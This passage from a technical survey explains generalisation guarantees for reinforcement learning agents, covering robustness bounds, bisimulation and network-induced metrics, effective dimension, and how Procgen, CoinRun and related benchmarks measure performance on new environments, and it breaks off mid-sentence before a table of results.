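Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, reduced the dependence on $K$. Real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so most cells contain no training sample. Their bound on the expected loss minus the training loss uses the number of occupied cells, $|T|$, and keeps $K$ only inside a logarithm:

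$$\epsilon + \zeta\left((\sqrt{2}+1)\sqrt{\frac{|T|\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2|T|\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

Here $\zeta$ is the largest loss of the one predictor that training produced. On standard image datasets, Kawaguchi and colleagues found that only a tiny fraction of the cells were occupied.

This is a large improvement in theory, but the bound is still too large to be informative in the Atari example. The logarithm of $10^{7056}$ is about 16,000, so 10,000 samples are too few even if they all fall in the same cell. To get fewer cells, Kawaguchi and colleagues also used a random projection to reduce each image to three numbers. This left 100 cells, and the roughly 60,000 training images in a typical dataset occupied fewer than 30 of them. For 30 occupied cells and a largest loss of 1, the newer formula gives 0.16 plus $\epsilon$, while Xu and Mannor's gives 0.05 plus $\epsilon$.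 The newer bound is better only when the total number of cells is vastly greater than the number occupied. Such coarse cells can also group very different images together, which may make $\epsilon$ large.

Xu and Mannor also prove that an algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust", meaning that for nearly all large test sets from the same source, the average loss does not noticeably exceed the training loss. Unlike their definition of robustness, this one does not refer to nearby samples or to every member of a cell, so the equivalence does not turn a good average into a guarantee about the worst case.

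### Why the guarantee stops at the training distribution

The theorem compares the training loss with the expected loss under the distribution the training samples came from. A change of environment can invalidate this comparison in two ways.

A bound on the expected loss in one environment may not hold in another, for two reasons. First, the agent may meet different inputs. If a new environment moves 20% of the probability into cells that contained no training samples, the expected loss can rise by as much as 0.2, however small the bound was for the old environment. Second, the same input may have a different loss. For example, when the agent can't observe friction, the same input can come from a dry road, where braking late is safe, or a slippery one, where it causes a crash. No division of the inputs into cells can separate these cases.

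Even within one environment, the samples that a reinforcement learning agent collects are not independent. Xu and Mannor give a version of the theorem for samples from a Markov chain that forgets its starting point at a steady rate. Its second term is

$$M\,\sqrt{\frac{T}{\alpha}}\;\sqrt[4]{\frac{8K\ln 2 + 8\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $T$ and $\alpha$ describe how quickly the chain forgets. In the most favourable case, $T = \alpha = 1$, the chain forgets everything at each step. The earlier example with 100 cells and 10,000 samples then gives 0.49 instead of 0.12, and bringing this formula down to 0.12 would take about 2.8 million samples.

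The chain must also stay the same throughout, as it does when a program learns to predict the returns of one fixed policy. An agent that is still improving its policy keeps changing the chain that produces its data, so the theorem does not cover ordinary training.

### Distances that the task defines

These theorems don't require the images in a cell to look similar. It would make more sense to group states that matter to the agent in the same way. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) compares several distances between states that could be used for this.

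The *identity metric*, at one extreme, puts every state at distance 1 from every other, so nothing the agent learns in one state carries over to another. The *trivial metric*, at the other extreme, puts all states at distance 0, so an agent that followed it would generalise everything it learned to every state, even where that is inappropriate.

The *bisimulation metric* lies between them. Two states are close if every action gives similar rewards in both and leads to similar futures:

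$$d(x,y) = \max_{a}\Big(|R^a_x - R^a_y| + \gamma\, W_d(P^a_x, P^a_y)\Big).$$

$R^a_x$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $x$, and $P^a_x$ is the distribution of next states. The Wasserstein distance $W_d$ between two distributions is the smallest average distance we would have to move probability to turn one into the other. Since $d$ appears on both sides of the formula, we can compute it by starting with $d = 0$ everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

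For a small example, take two rooms with two buttons each. Pressing either button gives a reward and ends the episode.

| | Left button | Right button |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in room X | 1 | 0 |
| Reward in room Y | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The distance between the rooms is the larger difference, 0.7. Suppose one corridor leads to X and another to Y, with no reward on the way and a discount factor of 0.9. The distance between the corridors is then $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$. If the second corridor instead led to X or Y with equal probability, we would only have to move half the probability from Y to X, and the distance would be 0.315. Repainting the walls would not change any of these distances.

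Le Lan and colleagues show that the best return obtainable after any given action differs between two states by at most their bisimulation distance. Copying a value from a known state to a nearby one therefore introduces an error no larger than that distance.

The example also shows why they consider the metric too conservative. The left button is best in both rooms, and the best returns differ by only 0.2, but the metric puts the rooms 0.7 apart because of the right button, which a good agent would never press. A version that considers only one policy's actions would give a distance of 0.2 for a policy that always presses left, but it changes whenever the policy does. Another version, lax bisimulation, lets an action in one state match a different action in the other, so two rooms that are mirror images have a distance of 0.

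Le Lan and colleagues generated 100 random MDPs with 200 states and five actions each. They hid the values of some states and estimated each one using the value of the nearest known state under the metric being tested. The bisimulation metric did poorly. Lax bisimulation did much better at estimating state values, but it was no use for estimating the values of particular actions, because it may match "left" in one state with "right" in another. A distance defined as the difference in optimal action values did particularly well at estimating action values, but computing it requires the values the agent is trying to learn.

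Computing the bisimulation metric is also slow. Even with a complete model of the environment, the time grows with at least the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the number of states multiplies the time by at least 32. An exact calculation is infeasible for an agent that learns from images.

These distances describe the task and may not match which inputs a network treats as similar. The wall colour has no effect on the bisimulation metric but may greatly change a network's response. Conversely, if we treat the dry and slippery roads as parts of one larger MDP, the same speed and distance on the two roads are different states with a positive bisimulation distance. Yet a network that receives only speed and distance gets identical inputs for both states and must treat them as the same.

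### The distance inside a network

A trained network defines its own distances between inputs, called its *induced metric*. To measure the distance between two inputs, researchers usually feed both to the network, record the activations in some layer, and calculate the distance between the two lists of numbers. The result depends on several choices unrelated to the agent's behaviour.

Whether a network treats two inputs as similar depends on the layer. Suppose a network's last hidden layer has two units, and its output is their sum. Inputs that produce activations of (3, 0) and (0, 3) are far apart in the hidden layer, but both give an output of 3. Measuring only the output is not enough, because two states can have the same value for different reasons and need different actions.

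The distance also depends on the scale of each unit, which is partly arbitrary. Suppose a reference input produces the activations (0, 0), input B produces (1, 0), and input C produces (0, 2). B is nearer to the reference, at a distance of 1 against 2. Now multiply the first unit's activation by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

| | Distance from reference to B | Distance from reference to C | Nearer input |
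|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1 | 2 | B |
| Rescaled network | 10 | 2 | C |

Multiplying the first unit's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. In a network of rectified linear units, which output zero until their weighted input becomes positive, we can scale the activation this way by multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by 10. The original and rescaled networks would choose the same actions and earn the same return in every environment, but comparing their activations gives different answers about which input is more similar to the reference.

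We could remove this ambiguity by multiplying each activation by its outgoing weight before measuring the distance. But that is another choice, and the resulting distance leaves out any feature that the network represents but does not currently use.

Another way to define similarity is to ask how learning from one input changes the output for another. If the network has parameters $\theta$ and output $f(x)$, and a training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the output for $x$ towards a target $y$, the output for another input $x'$ changes by approximately

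$$\eta\,(y - f(x))\,\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

Researchers call this effect *interference*. If the product of the two gradients is large and positive, correcting the output for $x$ also pushes the output for $x'$ in the same direction. If it is near zero, the network learns about the two inputs separately, as a lookup table would. If it is negative, correcting the output for one input pushes the other in the opposite direction.

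Interference is more directly related to generalisation than activations are, but rescaling changes it too. Consider an update to only the outgoing weights of the last hidden layer. The gradient for each input is then its list of activations. If the training input has activations (1, 1), its dot product with B's activations is 1 and with C's is 2, so the update affects C twice as much as B. After the same rescaling, the training input has activations (10, 1), B has (10, 0) and C has (0, 2). The dot products are now 100 and 2, so the update affects B fifty times as much as C. Two networks that currently behave identically would therefore generalise differently from their next update.

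The inputs a network treats as similar change as it trains. An agent's early value estimates can be erratic, and learning them can have lasting effects. Lyle trained networks on rapidly varying targets, then retrained them on a value function, and found that they interpolated poorly between known points. Lyle concludes that deep reinforcement learning agents are prone to memorisation because their early targets lack structure, and proposes distilling the agent into a new network, which never has to learn those targets.

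### How fast can a network's output change?

If we knew how fast a network's loss can change as its input changes, we could calculate $\epsilon$ in Xu and Mannor's theorem directly. The largest possible ratio of change in output to change in input is called the Lipschitz constant. If the loss has a Lipschitz constant $c$ and no two points in a cell are more than $\gamma$ apart, then $\epsilon$ is at most $c\gamma$. (In this formula $\gamma$ is a distance, not a discount factor.)

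Xu and Mannor give an easily computed upper limit on the constant. If the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most $\alpha$, and the slope of each unit's response is at most $\beta$, then a network with $d$ layers can multiply a change in its input by at most $\alpha^d\beta^d$. For five layers with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 1$, the limit is 3,125. With cells 0.1 wide, this gives $\epsilon = 312.5$, which is useless when losses are at most 1. The limit is so high because it assumes that every layer amplifies the change as much as possible, which may never happen in a real network.

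The exact constant is much harder to find. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularity of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that computing it is NP-hard even for a two-layer network. In a network with one hidden layer of 100 rectified linear units, each unit is either on or off, which allows up to $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{30}$. The output has a constant slope within each combination, and the Lipschitz constant is the steepest of these slopes. With suitable weights, finding the steepest slope is the same as dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them, which is an NP-hard problem.

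An exact constant would also be of limited use, because it describes the network's steepest slope across all inputs, including those that only an adversary would choose. It could be large even if the network responds smoothly to every image the agent will receive.

### Does distance in the network predict failure?

A distance with arbitrary features can still be useful if it predicts where an agent fails. Witty and colleagues tested this on their Amidar agent by measuring how far the network's last-layer activations for the altered games were from those for the training data. The distances were larger where the agent did worse, and especially large when the player started in a new place or some segments were already filled, the two conditions in which the agent mostly stood still.

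In this case, the network responded to the altered boards as unfamiliar, although a person would consider them almost unchanged. The arbitrary scale of the units matters less here because all the measurements come from one fixed network, but it would matter if we compared distances from two different agents. The result comes from one agent and one game, and it compares whole conditions, so it does not show how reliably distance would identify a single state in which the agent is about to fail.

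Witty and colleagues point out that a network could also fail in the opposite way, by responding almost identically to states that differ in an important respect. An operator who treated a small distance as a sign of safety would miss these failures.

Instead of measuring the distance between individual states, we can ask how much a network's features allow the agent to learn about all states from a few. Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with the *effective dimension*. Let $\Phi$ be a table with one row for each of $S$ states and one column for each of $k$ features. Then

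$$d_{\text{eff}}(\Phi) = S\,\max_i \|P_\Phi e_i\|^2.$$

$P_\Phi$ projects a list of values, one for each state, onto the closest list that a weighted sum of the features can produce, and $e_i$ is the list with a 1 for state $i$ and 0 elsewhere. If we fit a weighted sum of the features to one observed value for every state, $\|P_\Phi e_i\|^2$ is the weight that state $i$'s own observation has in its fitted value. A weight near 1 means that the other states provide almost no information about state $i$.

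The effective dimension lies between the number of independent features and the number of states. With 100 states and one feature that has the same value in every state, each state has a weight of 1/100 in its own estimate, so the effective dimension is 1. If the feature is instead nonzero in only one state, that state has a weight of 1 and the effective dimension is 100, the same as for a lookup table.

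Le Lan and colleagues prove an error bound for value estimates that holds once there are at least $8\,d_{\text{eff}}\ln(6k/\delta)$ samples. With ten features ($k = 10$), 10,000 states and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), that is about 570 samples if the effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ is 10, and about 570,000 if it is 10,000. The theorem covers predicting a fixed policy's returns from features fixed in advance and, in its main form, assumes that states are sampled uniformly from the whole state space. An agent that learns its features while choosing its own actions meets none of these conditions.

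The effective dimension has the advantage of avoiding the rescaling problem. It depends only on which lists of values the features can produce in combination, and multiplying one feature by 10 does not change those lists.

Le Lan and colleagues tested whether effective dimension is informative in practice by measuring it for five deep reinforcement learning agents on 60 Atari games. They could not list every state, so they used 32,768 states from recorded games instead. Agents with a lower effective dimension tended to score higher, and the ranking of the five agents by effective dimension matched their ranking by score. Effective dimension also began to rise later in training, which the researchers take as a sign of overfitting.

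This is a correlation among five agents that differ in many other ways, and the scores come from the games on which the agents trained. Le Lan and colleagues therefore also tried to lower the effective dimension by penalising large activations in an agent that learned from a fixed set of recorded data. Across 17 games, the average return rose significantly, and the effective dimension was lower for the first 80 iterations. But the penalty also prevented a known problem in which the features become redundant and the network can represent fewer distinct value functions. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects, so the experiment does not prove that better generalisation caused the improvement.

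### Can we train the network to use the right distance?

If a network's own distance is arbitrary, we could try to train it to match one that the task defines. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, show when this would work. Their network turns each state $s$ into a list of features $\phi(s)$, and learns to predict from these features the next reward and the next features. For any policy whose predicted value changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between features, the true values of an action in two states satisfy

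$$|Q(s_1,a) - Q(s_2,a)| \le K\,d(\phi(s_1),\phi(s_2)) + \frac{2(L_R + \gamma K L_P)}{1-\gamma}.$$

$L_R$ and $L_P$ are the largest errors in predicting the reward and the next features. If the predictions are perfect, two states with the same features must have the same value. But small errors add up over time. With a discount factor of 0.99, $K = 1$ and $L_R = L_P = 0.01$, the last term is almost 4. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can reach 100, so this error is tolerable.

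$L_R$ and $L_P$ are the largest errors over all states and actions, including those the agent has never visited, so nobody can measure them in a large environment. Gelada and colleagues also give guarantees based on average errors, which can be measured, but an average over visited states does not limit the error in an unfamiliar one. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) has a similar gap, because its bound on the error of learned values assumes that the learned distance is within a fixed margin of the true bisimulation metric, which is what most needs checking.

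Many algorithms nevertheless train a network so that distances between its features match an estimate of the bisimulation metric or a related distance. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, tested five of these algorithms on 370 combinations of a simulated robot task and a distraction, such as random noise or videos in the background. Earlier studies had mostly reported returns, which do not show whether the network has learned the intended distance.

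Luo and colleagues measured this more directly. They took a state and redrew it with different noise, and calculated the average distance between the features of the two versions. They then did the same for pairs of observations chosen at random. If these averages are Pos and Neg, the *denoising factor* is

$$\mathrm{DF} = \frac{\mathrm{Neg} - \mathrm{Pos}}{\mathrm{Neg} + \mathrm{Pos}}.$$

If two versions of the same state are on average 1 unit apart and random pairs are 3 units apart, the factor is 0.5. A network that ignored the noise completely would have a factor of 1, and one that responded only to noise would have a factor of about 0. The factor stays the same if all the features grow by the same proportion, but it can change if only one grows. It is averaged over states that the agent's own policy visits, so a high factor is weak evidence about how the network treats other states.

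The results give limited support to metric learning. SAC and a DeepMDP-style agent, which also learned to predict rewards and its own next features, were strong competitors without any explicit metric training. One of the most widely used metric-learning methods did worst. On tasks where the agent received numbers instead of images, the most successful metric-learning method owed much of its success to predicting its own next features. Normalising the features also made a large difference, raising the DeepMDP agent's return from 168 to 926 out of a possible 1,000 on one hard task in which a simulated finger turns an object.

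To isolate the effect of learning a metric, Luo and colleagues trained a separate network on that objective alone while a standard agent collected the data. The network learned to filter out some noise, but less than one trained only to predict its own next features. Training and testing used the same kind of noise, so the comparison covers only new samples from the training distribution.

This may be partly because the algorithms use versions of the bisimulation metric that depend on the current policy or on random pairs of next states, since the exact metric is too hard to estimate. In theory the exact metric ignores irrelevant noise completely, but Luo and colleagues show that these versions are not guaranteed to, even when the policy is optimal.

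Another problem is how to measure distance between features during training. Roh, Bae and Choi (2026), in *PAMD*, argue that a fixed formula, such as straight-line distance, may be too rigid to match the distances of the task. But if a second network can learn any distance between each pair of inputs, it may match the target while the features hardly improve. A close match would then be no evidence that the features are well organised, and the agent would gain little, because its policy uses the features and not the learned distance.

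Their compromise is a weighted distance,

$$\delta(z,z') = \sqrt{(z-z')^\top G(z,z')\,(z-z')},$$

in which $z$ and $z'$ are the features of the two inputs and $G$ is a matrix of weights that the algorithm learns for each pair. The weights must make every difference between features count for something, and their overall size is fixed. In the earlier rescaling example, $G$ could give the first feature a hundredth of the weight of the second, which would make B the nearer input again. Roh and colleagues report that this distance substantially improved the final performance of several recent algorithms on control tasks with image inputs.

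Even a network that learned the bisimulation metric perfectly would have learned it for only one reward function. In one task from *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026), the reward at first depended on both coordinates of a position, $x$ and $y$. When the researchers changed the reward to depend only on $x$, the learned features became much less sensitive to $y$. Ignoring $y$ is correct for that reward, but if the agent later has to reach a particular $y$, its features may no longer distinguish the positions it needs to tell apart.

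## What shows that an agent does well on average in environments it has not met?

The evidence has to come from testing the agent in new environments, because we cannot yet use distances within its network to predict which ones it will handle. Researchers usually train the agent on some environments from a generator, as in Procgen, and then average its returns in new environments drawn from the same generator. If the draws are independent, this average estimates the agent's expected return over the generator's distribution of environments.

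### How many test environments are enough?

The formula that gave the margin of error for held-out photographs, known as Hoeffding's bound, also works for environments. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the average over the test environments has these margins of error at 95% confidence:

| Test environments | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.096 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 |

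With five environments, a score of 0.5 rules out nothing at all. Halving the margin takes four times as many environments.

The sample size is the number of environments, not the number of frames or episodes. An agent that plays a thousand episodes on each of five levels produces a very precise average for those five levels and little information about a sixth. Suppose that an agent's average return varies from one environment to another with a standard deviation of $\sigma_b$, and that its return varies between episodes in the same environment with a standard deviation of $\sigma_w$. With $n$ environments and $k$ episodes in each, the standard error of the overall average is

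$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}}.$$

If an agent's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 between environments and 0.3 between episodes in the same environment, then 10,000 episodes spread over 10 environments give a standard error of 0.095 for its average score. Spreading the same number of episodes over 1,000 environments reduces the standard error to 0.010. Running more episodes in each environment reduces only the part of the error that comes from variation between episodes in the same environment.

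Hoeffding's bound holds however the returns are distributed, so it is often wider than necessary. If an agent's returns in 30 test environments all fall between 0.7 and 0.8, the usual standard error will be far smaller than the 0.25 margin from Hoeffding's bound. But a small sample can miss a rare kind of environment in which the agent fails. If such environments make up 2% of the distribution, the chance of drawing none is 55% with 30 draws and about 2% with 200.

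The bound also assumes that nobody used the test environments to choose the agent. If a researcher tests 100 finished agents on the same 200 environments and keeps the best, the margin must widen from 0.096 to 0.144 to cover all 100 averages at once. If the researcher keeps adjusting the agents in response to their scores, even the wider margin no longer holds. The researcher can avoid both problems by making these choices on a third set of environments, the validation set, before running the final test.

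In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who can observe everything in a few training environments but receives only a score from the validation environments, for example because a client will not reveal what happened inside its computer network. Their method repeatedly adjusts the reward used in training and keeps the adjustments that raise the average validation score. In simulated robot tasks, the resulting agents did better than ordinary PPO agents in test environments used neither for training nor for adjusting the reward. Usaratniwart and colleagues note that averages over a small number of independently drawn environments can differ significantly from the expected return. The search also favours adjustments that happen to suit the particular validation environments, so only the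 test score is a fair estimate of average performance in new ones.

### One agent or a training method?

The margins above apply to one frozen agent. Running the same algorithm again with a different random seed may produce a better or worse agent, and testing in more environments does not reduce this variation. In CoinRun, one type of network trained on 1,000 levels solved 84.8% of new levels on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points across five training runs. Cobbe and colleagues tested each agent on 10,000 episodes, which is enough to estimate that agent's score to within 1.4 points. That margin is all someone needs if they plan to use one of these five agents, but someone who plans to train a new agent with the same method needs to know how much the runs vary.

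The spread between runs depends on what the researcher changes from one run to the next. Cobbe and colleagues drew new training levels for every run of their main CoinRun experiment, so the spread includes variation from the choice of levels. When they compared networks on 500 levels, they used the same 500 in every run, so the spread doesn't account for the chance that those levels happened to suit one network.

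A method can also look best by luck when it is judged on only a few runs. Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, searched automatically for good training schedules for two simulated control tasks, judging each candidate by three or four runs. They then retrained the most promising candidates with eight or ten runs. The rankings changed substantially, and some of the apparent winners fell below the ordinary baseline. This is expected when a search tries more than a hundred candidates, because some reach the top through lucky runs.

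### How test scores grow with the number of training levels

Cobbe and colleagues used CoinRun to make some of the first detailed measurements of how many training levels an agent needs. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and another group on an unlimited number. They used two convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. One had three layers and was common in Atari research, and the other was deeper. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

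| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

An agent that had solved nearly all of its 100 training levels failed on a third of new ones. The agents with an unlimited supply of levels played about two million during training. In the same number of steps, an agent with 100 levels would have played each of them roughly 20,000 times.

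The training score is a poor guide to which network does better on the test. With 500 levels, the two networks differ by 1.3 points in training and by almost 10 on the test. With 100 levels, the deeper network has no advantage on the test, so a comparison at that size alone would not have shown the difference of more than 17 points at 4,000 levels. A ranking of methods therefore holds only for the number of training levels used in the comparison.

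The number of training levels an agent needs to do well on new ones also depends on the game. Cobbe and colleagues built a maze task in which the agent sees only the nearby squares and needs memory to search efficiently. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 training mazes. In a harder version of CoinRun with many coins per level, agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones.

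Cobbe and colleagues repeated the measurement on all 16 Procgen games, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, the training score also rose once the set passed a certain size, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set usually lowers it. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the mix of easy and hard levels, which acts as a curriculum. What an agent learns on the easy levels helps it with the hard ones, if it learns something the levels have in common.

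In another Procgen experiment, agents always played the same levels in the same order, as in many Atari games, and advanced only by completing each one. They became competent on the first several levels of most games, but tests on randomly ordered levels from the full distribution showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general. The agents rarely got past the twentieth level, so they had effectively trained on about 20 levels, mostly the first few. This is consistent with what the CoinRun figures suggest for so small a training set.

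Cobbe and colleagues also tried several remedies in CoinRun, using 500 training levels. Four standard methods from supervised learning raised the test score: penalising large weights, switching off random units during training, covering parts of the image with coloured rectangles, and normalising the network's activations. Making the agent act more randomly during training helped more than any of these, although the researchers expect that benefit to vary greatly between games.

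### Can an agent memorise thousands of levels?

A gap between training and test scores shows that an agent relied on something specific to its training levels, but not how much it can memorise. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018; not the Zhang who led the Thrower study) tested this in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using mazes in which an agent collects objects with positive rewards and avoids objects with negative ones. In some training sets, they reversed the sign of each object's reward with a probability of one half, and each maze kept the same reversals whenever it came up again. The test mazes kept the original rewards. In these training sets, an object's appearance gives no clue to its value, so an agent can succeed only by remembering each maze separately.

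The highest possible reward in every maze was 2.1. These are the averages for the three best agents with convolutional networks in each condition:

| Training mazes | True rewards, training | True rewards, test | Random signs, training | Random signs, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

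The agents memorised 1,000 mazes almost perfectly and still earned more than half the possible reward on 10,000. In the Thrower experiments, agents could not memorise altered rewards for 100 seeds, so how much agents can memorise varies with the task and the network.

A large capacity for memorisation does not prevent an agent from generalising. The same networks did very well on new mazes when the true rewards gave them a rule to learn. Zhang and colleagues explain this partly by the network's design. A convolutional network treats an object much the same wherever it appears, and in the ordinary mazes an object's value does not depend on its position. Networks without this property reached the same perfect training score on 1,000 ordinary mazes, but earned 1.6 on new ones instead of 2.0. Convolutional networks with more capacity could memorise more of the random mazes, yet still did better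 than the others on new ordinary mazes.

The researchers also checked whether the random disturbances common in Atari research would reveal that an agent had memorised its mazes. They retested agents trained without any disturbance on their training mazes, adding random starting positions, sticky actions, or both. The scores stayed high even for agents that did badly on new mazes. Sticky actions push an agent slightly off its route, but a network that recognises the maze can find its way back. These disturbances therefore cannot replace testing on new levels for an agent that sees the screen.

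### How researchers use these benchmarks now

Researchers still use CoinRun and Procgen, mostly as a convenient way to compare training methods. Xie and Zhang (2025), for example, used Procgen to study their adversarial method. In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin and Elbers (2025) trained 3,000 CoinRun agents on 20 levels each and tested every agent on 500 new levels, which gives a margin of error of about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then trained a second network to predict an agent's test score from its weights alone. They added this predicted score to PPO's training objective and report that the resulting agents generalised better than ordinary ones.

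Each of these agents trained for only 150,000 steps, compared with 256 million in the original CoinRun experiments, so the result concerns small agents early in training. The predictor also learned from earlier agents' scores on new levels. Those levels therefore act as a kind of validation set for the improved agents, and a fair test of these agents must use different levels.

In 2018, an agent trained on unlimited levels solved 98% of CoinRun levels. The benchmark can still measure how well an agent does after training on a few hundred levels or fewer, and Procgen's protocols, which use 200 or 500 training levels, serve the same purpose. A high score on either is evidence only about levels from one generator. Developers of language-model agents also have to decide which environments to hold out, but seldom have a generator that covers everything their agents will meet.

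### Test environments outside the training range

Hoeffding's bound no longer helps when the test environments come from a different distribution. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) introduces a benchmark for comparing the two cases. It uses six simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole and making a robot walk, each with two or three adjustable physical parameters. Every task has three versions. In the fixed version, the parameters never change. In the random version, each episode draws them from a range around the usual values. In the extreme version, each parameter comes from just below or just above that range. For one walking robot, joint friction is 0.8 in the fixed version, between 0.5 and 1.1 in the random version, and either 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 in the extreme version.

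Packer and colleagues scored agents by whether they completed a task, such as walking 20 metres, rather than by return, because returns would be hard to compare between environments. A heavier robot, for example, uses more energy and so earns less reward for the same walk.

They report three figures for each algorithm. "Default" is the success rate when agents train and test on the fixed version. "Interpolation" is the success rate when they train and test on the random version, which measures statistical generalisation across environments. (Witty and colleagues used "interpolation" for performance in off-policy states.) "Extrapolation" combines three tests in which the training and test versions differ. The table shows averages over all six tasks for agents without memory. A2C is another standard algorithm, and EPOpt is a modification that trains mainly on the tenth of episodes with the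 lowest reward.

| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| PPO with EPOpt | 85% | 85% | 59% |

Ordinary algorithms did fairly well on new parameter values from the training range (interpolation), even though the agents could not observe the parameters. They did worse on values outside that range (extrapolation), and results varied widely between tasks. In pole balancing, A2C completed 100% of interpolation tests and 94% of extrapolation tests. On a one-legged hopping robot, PPO completed 86% of tests with fixed parameters, but only 40% on interpolation and 10% on extrapolation. EPOpt improved PPO's results on three tasks and worsened them on the other three, while A2C with EPOpt mostly failed to learn even with fixed parameters. A method that uses memory, which should let an agent work out the parameters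 as it acts, was also hard to train.

The extrapolation figure needs care, because it is the geometric mean of three success rates:

- training on the fixed version and testing on the random one
- training on the fixed version and testing on the extreme one
- training on the random version and testing on the extreme one.

Two of the three tests therefore measure how an agent performs after training with no variety. Only the last shows whether an agent trained on a range of environments can perform well outside that range. An algorithm with success rates of 72%, 50% and 60% on the three tests gets an extrapolation score of 60%, and so does one with 90%, 60% and 40%, although the first is much better on the last test.

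The size of the drop also depends on the benchmark's design. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the fixed version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. The results show that going beyond the training range can be much harder, but not how much performance an agent would lose in another application. Every parameter in the extreme version lies outside its training range at the same time, so we cannot tell from a failure there which parameter was responsible.

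### Finding out which change did the damage

Kirk and colleagues also argue that benchmarks consisting entirely of generated levels limit the precision of research. If an agent solves 99% of its CoinRun training levels and 67% of new ones, researchers cannot tell from the scores whether unfamiliar artwork or unfamiliar layouts caused the failures, because a single seed sets both. Seeds also have no meaningful order. Level 201 is no more like level 200 than like level 4,000,000, so a researcher cannot train on a middle range of seeds and test on the extremes.

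Their remedy is to combine generated content with factors that the experimenter can control. They contrast Procgen's seeds with a set of robot tasks in which separate parameters set the colours and the camera angle. Such control lets researchers ask more specific questions. For example, they could test separately whether a block-stacking agent can build new arrangements, build higher than it did in training, or handle blocks of a new colour.

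Random generation still has an important advantage, because it provides the independent draws from a distribution that Hoeffding's bound requires. A few friction values chosen by hand are not a random sample. A researcher can combine the two approaches by setting friction by hand and testing each value on many randomly generated layouts, but the number of test environments grows quickly. A margin of 0.096 at each of five friction values takes 1,000 environments, and adding five payloads in every combination takes 5,000.

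Some factors are also harder to control than others. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* separates conditions that the environment imposes, such as gravity, from those that the agent's behaviour affects, such as its battery charge. A tester can hold gravity constant for an episode, but can set only the starting charge. In the terms used here, the charge is part of the state, not a context.

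*Before We Adapt* shows what controlled changes can reveal. It concerns world models, which are learned predictors of what each action will lead to, and which an agent can use to plan. The researchers trained two kinds of world model in a single room of a grid world and then measured how well they predicted the next step elsewhere, without further learning. The rules of movement were the same everywhere. The measure was

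$$G = \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\text{prediction error in the new setting}}{\text{average error in the training room}}\right),$$

so a value of 1 means ten times the usual error.

The other rooms differed in both location and layout, so the researchers added tests that changed only one. In the simplest, they moved the whole room 26 or 39 squares to one side without rearranging its walls or obstacles. A model that received the agent's global coordinates made larger errors after the move, although every action had the same effect as before. A model that received the distances to the nearest obstacles was much more stable, and a model that received both fell in between. Changing only the layout also caused errors near the moved obstacles, but for a different reason, since coordinates alone do not show where the obstacles are now.

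The researchers acknowledge that the distance measurements were designed to be insensitive to this kind of move, so they represent an optimistic case. The experiment measures prediction error, not return. A planner may choose the right action despite a poor prediction, or fail because of one small error beside a wall. One training room and a handful of test conditions are enough to identify a cause of failure, but not to estimate an average over all possible rooms.

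Mráz and Biedenkapp also control one factor at a time, and they do measure returns. They varied the length of the pole in a balancing task, and the position of a load on a two-legged walker and on a racing car. Their tests cover values inside, below and above the training range. In ordinary training the value stays fixed throughout each episode. In their alternative, it drifts, oscillates or jumps during the episode, while every test still uses fixed values. Some agents received the current value as an extra input and others did not. The scores below are averages over all the test values, leaving out the highest and lowest quarter of training runs:

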